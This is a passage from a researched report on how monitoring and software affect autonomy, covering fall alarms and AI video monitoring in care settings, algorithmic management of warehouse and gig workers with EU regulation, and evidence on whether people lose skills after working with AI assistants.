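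In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne either to reduce their use of alarms or to stop using them. Hospital managers and clinicians had agreed in advance that up to 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days would be acceptable in exchange for fewer alarms. Reducing alarm use only just met this standard, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00 extra falls. The limit for stopping altogether was 3.68, so the researchers could not rule out an unacceptable increase.

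Patients on wards that aimed to eliminate alarms reported less disturbed sleep but were less likely to have their call bell, table and phone within reach. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether these patients got out of bed more often, although removing the alarms might have been expected to have that effect.

### Care homes

Nursing homes in the United States also have a reason to report few falls, because CMS publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury on a website that families use to compare homes. The homes supply these figures themselves. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department, compared the homes' reports with hospital claims for residents on Medicare and found that the homes had left out 43 per cent of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay. The inspector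 general could find the missing falls because hospitals had billed for them. The same check would not detect that a resident had stopped walking to breakfast, because no bill records it.

Inspectors do look for some of these losses. CMS once warned state inspectors that alarms could make residents afraid to move, increase their dependence on staff and infringe on their freedom, dignity and privacy, but it neither required nor banned them. CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), a form for inspectors, includes questions about why a resident has an alarm and whether she is hesitant or afraid to move. These questions directly concern independence, but an inspector's finding about one resident is not a figure anyone can track from month to month.

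Staff can also encourage dependence without an alarm or a target. The psychologist Margret Baltes spent years observing how nursing home residents and staff responded to each other. Staff usually gave attention and more help to residents who accepted help with tasks such as washing and dressing, and usually ignored residents when they did these tasks themselves. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script.

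Baltes's explanation did not assume that staff were careless or unkind. Helping is a carer's job, and a resident who needs help gets company, which may be worth more to her than buttoning her own blouse. Dependence can therefore give her some control. Baltes's observations show which behaviour brought attention, but not how much ability residents lost as a result.

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested the opposite approach in an experiment published in 1976, with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told 47 residents that they were responsible for running their own lives. They could choose a plant and look after it, and they decided which night to watch a film. On the other floor, he told 44 residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. These residents also received plants, but the nurses watered them,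 and the staff decided which night each resident would see the film.

Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin combined ratings from the residents, nurses and an interviewer, and judged that 93 per cent of the residents with more responsibility had improved, compared with 21 per cent of the others. By the 18-month follow-up, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility (15 per cent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others (30 per cent).

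The deaths made the experiment famous, but they are weak evidence. Rodin and Langer later corrected the published statistics, which had overstated how unlikely the difference was to arise by chance. A standard comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the gap could easily be chance. Each condition also had only one floor, so a better nurse or friendlier neighbours on one of them could have produced the same result. And the residents received a speech, a plant and a choice of film night together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It does make it plausible that small choices of the kind the invented residence withdrew improve how residents feel and behave.

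### Monitoring with AI

Software can now detect much more than a pressure pad can. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a system on a cancer ward in South Korea. Ceiling cameras recorded the shared bedrooms day and night. Software estimated each patient's posture and alerted nurses when someone lay or sat on the floor, squatted or bent at the waist.

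Lee and colleagues compared 3,002 admissions before the camera system arrived with 3,002 similar ones afterwards. There were 20 falls before and 17 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for body mass index and assessed fall risk, the odds of a fall were higher with the cameras, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much. The study counted only falls in patients' rooms, since there were no cameras in the corridors. A patient who started walking in the corridor would not have affected the results unless she fell after returning to her room.

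Lee and colleagues recommend that future systems identify risky behaviour before a fall happens. Such a system could alert a nurse in time to walk with the patient. But patients need to practise the movements that precede a fall, such as sitting up, standing and reaching, so earlier warnings also give staff more occasions to stop that practice.

Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) found better results in a randomised trial at three French nursing homes between 2012 and 2017, reported in *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*. An automated camera system ran in some residents' bedrooms from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. and alerted staff after a fall. Doctors could then review the images, with a committee's permission, and change the resident's care. Over a year, monitored residents had an average of 0.24 serious falls, compared with 0.49 for the others.

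That difference may be smaller than it looks. The trial's averages and percentages are based on all 213 residents who entered it, but only 164 completed the year. More residents dropped out of the monitored group than the other group, mostly because they died. If everyone who fell completed the year, 29 per cent of the monitored residents who completed it had a serious fall, compared with 40 per cent of the others. With groups of this size, chance could explain that gap.

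At the start of the trial, after six months and after a year, Sawadogo and colleagues also recorded how well residents managed daily tasks, how they walked and balanced, and how they rated their quality of life. They had the data to check whether monitored residents became more or less independent, but their published end-of-trial results cover only falls.

| Trial or study | What the researchers tested | Outcomes they reported | Mobility, choice or sense of control |
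|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Fewer or no alarms on 18 hospital wards | Falls, injuries, sleep, satisfaction, pressure sores, medication errors | Not among the outcomes |
| Sawadogo and colleagues | Automated night cameras in three nursing homes | Serious and minor falls | Daily function and mobility assessed, but no follow-up results given |
| Lee and colleagues | AI video monitoring on one hospital ward | Falls and injuries in patients' rooms | Not among the outcomes |

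Other recent studies also focus on falls. Gervasi, Perego and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients*, judged an Italian AI system by whether it reduced accidental falls among 362 patients. Danial, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients*, set out to test a motion-sensing system in a Malaysian stroke unit, and their team included a researcher from the company SmartPeep. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions, did assess how well participants managed daily activities, but only at enrolment, so it can't show whether this changed later.

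The older trials of bed alarms show that it's possible to measure function alongside falls. Asking residents whether they feel in control would cost even less.

### Does monitoring help people stay at home?

Sensors may protect the independence of people who would otherwise have to move into a care home. The most encouraging evidence comes from TigerPlace, a housing complex for older people in Missouri. Marilyn Rantz and colleagues at the University of Missouri put motion and bed sensors in some of the flats, and nurses visited when the data suggested that a resident's health was changing. In 2015 they reported that residents with sensors had lived there for an average of 4.3 years, compared with 2.6 years for those without.

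However, nobody assigned the sensors at random. Residents who agreed to have them may have been healthier or more determined to stay, and those who stayed longer had more time to agree. ATTILA, a trial in England, randomly assigned 495 people with dementia to either a full package of assistive technology and remote monitoring or a basic one with little more than alarms. Over two years, the full package did not significantly delay the move into residential care.

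Both results could be right. At TigerPlace, nurses who knew the residents were available to act on the data, and most residents did not have dementia. Sensors may help only where somebody can respond by treating an infection early or arranging physiotherapy. The response also determines what kind of life people have at home. A woman may stay in her own flat for another year, but if someone calls to check on her whenever she gets up at night, she may decide it's easier to stay in bed.

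## What happens to workers' autonomy when software manages for output?

The software in the invented residence managed the carers as well as the residents, and even set how many minutes a carer could spend on a shirt. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which means using software to do some or all of a human manager's work.

Algorithmic management is common, partly because the definition is broad enough to include software that only records working time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). According to its summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of American managers worked for firms that used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40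 per cent in Japan.

Surveys of workers give lower figures. One in four workers in the European Union (EU) gets a work schedule from an automatic system, and one in five gets tasks that way, according to a survey by the European Commission's research centre cited in *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025) by the Brussels think tank CEPS.

### What the software decides

In *Algorithms as work designers*, Parent-Rocheleau and Parker reviewed the research and identified six functions that software can now perform: monitoring, goal setting, performance management, scheduling, pay and dismissal. They argue that each can change a job's autonomy and workload, but that these effects are not inevitable. The table shows what similar functions could mean for a warehouse picker, who collects items for customers' orders.

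| Function | What the software does | What the picker no longer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Shows the next item and its shelf on her scanner | The order of the work and the route |
| Setting the pace | Counts down the seconds to the next scan | When to speed up and when to slow down |
| Monitoring | Records every gap between scans | Whether a short pause needs explaining |
| Rating | Ranks her by items per hour | What counts as good work |
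| Disciplining | Issues a warning when her rate drops | Little directly, but ignoring the other instructions becomes risky |

These functions restrict workers most when combined. A picker may be free to ignore the shortest route shown on her scanner, but she effectively has to follow it once the same software counts each detour against her hourly rate and warns her when the rate is too low. In 2019 The Verge published documents showing that Amazon's warehouse software tracked each worker's rate and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

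### Decision latitude and health

Such workers lose what Robert Karasek, an American researcher who studied stress at work, called "decision latitude" in 1979. This is the control people have over their work during the day, and it combines the authority to decide how to do a job with the chance to use and develop a range of skills.

Karasek used surveys from Sweden and the United States to compare workers' decision latitude with the demands of their jobs, such as speed and volume. Workers with high demands and little latitude, a combination researchers now call job strain, reported the most exhaustion and depression. Jobs with equally high demands but plenty of latitude, which Karasek called active jobs, were less harmful. If he was right, software that makes people work faster will do more harm when it also dictates the order and method of their work.

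The best-known evidence on physical health comes from Whitehall II, a long-running study of more than 10,000 British civil servants. Bosma and colleagues reported in 1997 that the odds of developing heart disease were 1.93 times as high for employees with low control over their work on two occasions, about three years apart, as for those with high control on both. The employees' grade and the usual risk factors, such as smoking, did not explain the difference. The link also appeared when personnel managers rated the jobs, which suggests it did not arise only because unhappy people described their jobs as more restrictive than they were.

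Kivimäki and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2012, when they pooled 13 European studies with almost 200,000 participants. People with job strain were 23 per cent more likely to develop coronary heart disease than people without it. If strain caused the whole difference, it would account for about 3.4 per cent of cases, far fewer than smoking does. Job strain requires high demands as well as low control, so the 23 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the one from Whitehall. Neither study assigned people to jobs at random, and people with restrictive jobs may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

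Losing control at work can therefore damage workers' health. Employers often record health even when they don't measure control, but the damage may take years to appear. A 2021 New York Times investigation found that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 per cent a year before the pandemic. If a picker leaves after eight months and develops heart disease a decade later, the warehouse's injury log will not include it.

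Other effects may appear sooner. *It's the autonomy, stupid*, an opinion piece by Sharp, the head of a safety-training company, cites standards that Britain's workplace safety regulator published in 2004. The standards cover six areas of work design, including how much say people have in how they work, and link poor management of these areas to ill health, lower productivity, accidents and sickness absence. An employer that tracks absence could notice a rise within months but might not connect it to the software.

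### Warehouses

The most detailed evidence on pace and injuries concerns Amazon. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for health and labour reported on an 18-month investigation. They described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study of two policies that the company adopted temporarily early in the pandemic. Amazon had stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets and had given workers more time off. The Soteria team linked both policies to fewer injuries and recommended changes, which the company did not adopt. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found the analysis unsound, and that its injury rates had fallen since 2019.

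Soteria does not show how much the speed targets mattered, because warehouses changed in many other ways in the spring of 2020, including how many people worked in them and how close together they stood. But the study did examine the link in the table that the others depend on, since the targets remained and only the penalty for missing them ended.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. In the robotic warehouses, robots bring the shelves to pickers, who stand in one place. Severe injuries were about 40 per cent less common there, but less severe ones were 77 per cent more common. The researchers suggest that robots take over some dangerous work, while workers repeat the same movements more often and face higher targets. An employer that tracked only severe injuries would conclude that the robots had made the work safer.

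Researchers can count injuries because American employers have to record them, but nobody has to record whether pickers can choose their next item. The evidence on workers' control consists mostly of interviews and their own accounts. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness* (2023) cites research on warehouses where software had fully taken over management tasks. Workers there often could not make small decisions about how to do their jobs, or even how to move their own limbs.

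### Drivers and offices

Since December 2017, most long-distance lorry drivers in the United States have had to use a device that records their driving hours automatically. It replaced paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. The rule was meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers. Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied its effects in 2021 and found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often, but crashes did not decrease. Drivers at small firms also received more citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding.

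A likely explanation is that drivers tried to cover the same distance before the clock ran out. The old logbooks had let them drive illegally long hours, but also let them stop for a nap or wait out bad traffic without losing working time. The device removed both freedoms. Tracking systems for delivery drivers may cause a similar problem. Companies often introduce them for safety, as the OECD notes, but the pressure to beat their times can make the work more dangerous.

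Delivery riders work under ratings, bonuses and automatic assignment of orders. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a Technical University of Dresden study that found riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year on the job. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that such pressures led them to accept unsafe orders. The accident figures alone don't measure how much of the danger comes from software, because delivery cycling was already dangerous before apps.

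In offices, monitoring does not reliably produce even the better performance that employers want from it. A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers, mostly from earlier studies of electronic monitoring. On average, monitored workers performed no better than others but were slightly more stressed. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that associates algorithmic monitoring of performance with greater strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family.

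Software can also increase output without giving orders. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a system that suggested replies to customer-support staff as they worked. Staff with the system resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour, with most of the gain going to the least experienced. They could ignore the suggestions, so they kept control over their answers, but people who rely on such help may lose skill.

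### Why many workers report more control

The most important evidence against a loss of autonomy comes from the OECD's surveys of workers. In early 2022 the OECD questioned 5,334 people in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. It asked those who used AI how the technology had changed their control over the order in which they did their tasks. In finance, 58 per cent said their control had increased and 20 per cent said it had decreased. In manufacturing, the figures were 59 and 21 per cent.

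Most users also enjoyed their jobs more, and more than half reported better mental health. Some of the safety improvements are easy to understand. At one Austrian manufacturer, workers used to risk accidents when operating a machine that straightens steel rods. Software now controls the machine, and the workers supervise it from behind a barrier.

These answers are hard to dismiss, but they come only from people who still had jobs after their employers adopted AI. The polling firm recruited them from paid online panels and excluded people without internet access. The survey did not cover warehousing or delivery. In finance, the most common uses of AI included data analysis and fraud detection, which are tools for employees rather than systems that supervise them.

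The question about control was also narrow, because it asked only about the order in which people did their tasks. A bank employee whose software ranks suspicious payments may be able to choose which to examine first, while her employer sets how many she must examine and by what method. She could truthfully report more control over the order even if she had lost control over everything else. About three-quarters of the AI users in each sector said AI had made them work faster. The researchers who ran the surveys warn against assuming that faster work was more stressful, because it often came with more control over the order of tasks. That combination fits Karasek's idea of an active job.

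Only about 7 per cent of workers in manufacturing and 6 per cent in finance said that AI managed them. These workers were more divided than other AI users about how AI had affected their control. They were more likely than other users to say it had increased their control in finance, but less likely in manufacturing. In finance, 85 per cent of those managed by AI said it had made them work faster, compared with 74 per cent of other users. In manufacturing, the two groups differed little on pace.

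Even this group is a poor guide to how pickers live. It contained at most a few hundred people, and graduates were more likely to belong to it than non-graduates. It also relied on people to report that AI managed them, so it missed those who didn't know. An employee might never find out that her manager receives automatic recommendations about her shifts.

The surveys and the warehouse research can both be right because they describe different jobs, and often software with different purposes. Researchers and politicians tend to investigate workplaces that already have a reputation for harsh conditions, so the warehouse research shows what can happen when software controls the work closely, but not how often it happens.

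Managers may also gain control when their workers do not. In the OECD's employer survey, which did not ask workers, 60 per cent of managers who used algorithmic tools said that the quality of their decisions had improved. The OECD attributes this partly to managers having more autonomy to decide. But 27 per cent of users thought that the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

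### Putting workers' preferences into the schedule

CEPS argues that the harm comes from what the software optimises, rather than from optimisation itself. Most scheduling systems are built around employers' needs, such as expected demand, minimum staffing and cost limits. CEPS proposes adding workers' preferences to the same calculation. Workers could rate tasks, name colleagues they like working with, and set a range of weekly hours and the minimum rest they need between shifts. The software would then look for a schedule that balances these preferences against cost.

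The mathematics is well established, and CEPS says organisations in health care, education and business already use systems that account for stable schedules, preferences or work-life balance. But it names none of them and gives no figures for what happened to output.

*Accommodating Employee Preferences* reviewed 31 papers on matching workers to tasks, concentrating on systems designed around workers' preferences. Even in these papers, the objective mentioned most often was minimising cost, and most papers had a single objective. Afriyie, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) developed a method for workers to model their own preferences and what they consider a fair division of work. An employer could then use these models to design or assess a scheduling system.

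A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap offers some evidence on output, although it tested management practices rather than a new objective for software. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues randomly assigned 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to adopt more stable scheduling practices or to serve as a comparison. All the stores had begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped keeping staff on call. Stores in the first group also tried measures such as regular start and finish times, an app for swapping shifts and a minimum number of hours for some staff. Over about nine months, the changes raised sales in these stores by 7 per cent and sales per hour worked by 5 per cent.

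Gap's stores therefore did not have to give up output to make schedules more stable. In terms of the earlier model, the old schedules left some slack. The experiment tested the measures as a package, and some stores also received extra staff, so it cannot show how much each measure contributed. Nor does it show that employers can meet every preference without losing output. Warehouses that promise next-morning delivery may have less room to adjust.

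Workers can have a schedule that suits them without having control over it. Software might learn that a carer dislikes early shifts and stop assigning them, without giving her any way to refuse the next change. CEPS wants workers to help decide what the software optimises and how much weight each goal receives, before an employer buys it. It points to a 2021 German law that lets works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a firm, bring in outside experts on AI. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to establish how often this would work.

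### Where EU action stands

At the start of December 2026, the EU had specific rules on algorithmic management only for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and delivery riders. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate people. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. Workers can contest important decisions and ask a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*.

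Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The directive mainly strengthens the power to challenge a system, so a rider may still have no say in how fast she must ride, even if she learns how the app measures her speed.

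Other EU laws only partly cover ordinary employees. The AI Act classifies some AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires oversight and transparency for them, but simpler scheduling and monitoring software can fall outside its definition of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts employers' use of personal data and some automated decisions but, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets.

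The European Commission plans to address these gaps in a Quality Jobs Act. In December 2025 it began consulting employers' organisations and trade unions, and the European Parliament adopted a resolution with its own recommendations, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). A second consultation, announced in *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), included algorithmic management among five priorities. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, this consultation ran until 28 September, and the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

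The responsible commissioner hoped that the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on it before it became law. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require employers to assess risks to workers' autonomy, as well as to their health and safety, before and while they use a system. Employers would then have a legal reason to examine autonomy, which their output figures don't measure.

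A separate set of proposals, the Commission's Digital Omnibus, could make existing systems harder to challenge. It would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR, to reduce costs for business. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past cases. In one, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber in 2023 to disclose some of the information drivers had requested about how its software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. According to the researchers, the proposed rules could let a company resist such a request by arguing that the driver wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

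## Do people who do better with AI become less able without it?

Sometimes they do. In experiments, school pupils and programmers who learned something new with an AI assistant knew less afterwards, on average, than people who had worked without one. The evidence on experienced professionals is mixed, and some students and workers have become better at working alone after using AI. Most researchers who study AI at work never test people again without the AI, so we can't tell from their studies whether those people became less able.

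### The missing figure

Answering this question requires measuring how well people do before they have the AI, while they use it, and after it is gone. Most evaluations report only the first two. The customer-support staff who resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour with suggested replies could have made that gain while learning from the suggestions or while forgetting how to write their own.

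A withdrawal test measures the third figure. The invented residence ran one by accident on the Monday without software, when staff found that some residents could no longer walk to the dining room. A trainee, however, usually improves with time whatever tools she uses, so after a year with AI she may be better than before but still worse than if she had never used it. Researchers therefore have to compare her with trainees who learned without AI.

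Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, point out that most studies have looked at the end product of AI assistance, such as lines of code or the quality of ideas. AI companies have far more data than any experimenter, but Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that usage logs contain people's tasks and the AI's output, but not whether users are becoming more able to do those tasks on their own. Fan claims only that nobody can tell from existing measurements whether AI has eroded skills across the population.

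The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe early evidence suggesting that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept AI output without enough scrutiny.

### Forgetting, never learning and not using

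People can be less able without AI because they have forgotten a skill or never learned it. They can also keep the skill but stop using it whenever a machine offers an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss problems because the system didn't flag them.

| What happens | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill fades | A doctor who used to find most growths now misses more of them | Switch the AI off and compare people with their own earlier results |
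| A skill never forms | A junior programmer never learns to find bugs | Switch the AI off and compare learners with others who never had it |
| People don't use their judgement | A radiologist accepts a wrong reading that she would have rejected on her own | Leave the AI on, make it wrong some of the time, and compare people with their unaided results |

The wrong test can miss the problem. A radiologist with automation bias may easily pass a withdrawal test, because she has to think for herself once the AI is off. Comparing a pupil's algebra with her earlier performance will show no decline if she never learned algebra in the first place.

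### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Finding more of them lowers patients' risk of developing and dying from bowel cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software. They looked only at procedures that the doctors carried out without it, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before it arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

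The drop was 6 percentage points, though some accounts describe it as 6 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the relative fall as about 21 per cent. If the patients in both periods were alike, the doctors were finding adenomas in 60 fewer people per thousand. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives a slightly larger drop of 6.3 points, from an earlier version of the results.

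The main weakness is that nobody assigned doctors or centres at random to get the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends. Detection remained lower after adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded.

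Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They were still using the software in other procedures, and may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark growths. One eye-tracking study found that viewers' eyes travelled less far across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor who carried that habit into unassisted procedures would miss growths she could still recognise if she looked at them.

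Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, collected all three figures. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before they had the software, 100 with it and 100 after they stopped using it. Together they did 5,013. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is quicker to record than adenomas, which require a laboratory result, but it is a less established measure.

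| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. As a group, they appeared to keep part of the gain in the last phase, mostly because three doctors with below-average rates did very few procedures then. The remaining gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for who did each procedure. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. Of the 13 doctors, six had lower detection rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates, and two had about the same.

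This null result contradicts the Polish one less directly than it might appear, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

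The Norwegian estimates are also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large a drop as in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the problem is the lack of a comparison group. Their first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and doctors in training might be expected to improve in that time, so a flat result could mean that they missed some of the learning they would otherwise have done.

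A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that unassisted detection held steady after the software arrived. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had the software, so it is again hard to say how much the high-detecting doctors would have improved anyway.

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that some parts of a skill may be more vulnerable than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. Most pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. But the researchers had no record of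 the pilots' performance before they flew automated aircraft, so they couldn't measure how much ability the pilots had lost.

### Pupils and programmers

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can assign them at random to work with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. After a mathematics lesson, some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a version with safeguards, which gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took a test without any help.

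According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but then scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but their test scores matched those of pupils without AI.

The safeguards prevented most of the harm, but pupils who had them did far better during practice without gaining any extra ability. A school that recorded only practice results would have judged both chatbots a great success. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

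The chatbot was based on GPT-4, and the ordinary version gave the right answer to only about half of the problems. Some of the harm might therefore come from pupils copying its mistakes, and newer models would make fewer of them. But a more reliable chatbot could also make copying more tempting. The test came straight after practice, so it can't show how much pupils in each group would have remembered a month later.

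Shen and Tamkin ran a similar experiment with adults. They recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, an add-on that lets a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers who had the assistant were not significantly faster on average, and they scored worse on the quiz. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The paper also gives the gap as 17 per cent, but its raw figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 per cent of the marks. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

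The biggest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks, typically three compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by making and fixing those mistakes. People also need debugging skills to check code that an AI has written, so a programmer who never learns to debug will be worse at supervising the tool.

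How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers into six patterns of use. Those who had the assistant write or repair everything averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked questions about the code it had written, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were also the second-fastest group.

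These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the groups had two to seven members and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. People who ask for explanations may already be more curious or better at programming, so the study can't show that telling everyone to ask for them would close the gap.

The session took about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Someone who expects to use a tool for years may take more care to understand it. On the other hand, programmers now often use agents that write, run and correct code with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to leave people with even less knowledge, but they didn't test any.

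In the researchers' first trial run, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 per cent, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Researchers who run a withdrawal test without such checks could easily miss a loss of skill, because some participants will still be using AI.

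In other experiments, using AI left people's own abilities unchanged. Shen and Tamkin describe one by Wu and colleagues, in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI but were no better at the next task when they worked alone. In another, by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not once it was taken away. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Employers should not expect this kind of support to train their staff, but the consultants were no less capable than before. A newer working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, suggests that AI may harm students' learning. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, it came out in June 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

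### Following a wrong answer

A person who could have solved a problem alone may give the wrong answer because an AI suggested it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

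In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right on questions where it was accurate, but 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

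Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a task, as when someone uses a calculator, and consider it broader than automation bias because people stop reasoning altogether instead of making particular errors. But the experiments measured which answers people gave, not how much they thought, so the results fit automation bias just as well.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better estimate of the harm, because it is measured against people who had no chatbot.

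An ordinary evaluation would probably miss this damage. With these figures, a chatbot would raise the average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it were right 95 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get about 69 per cent of the questions right, far more than on their own. An evaluator would have to look separately at the few questions the chatbot got wrong to see that people did worse on them than they would have alone.

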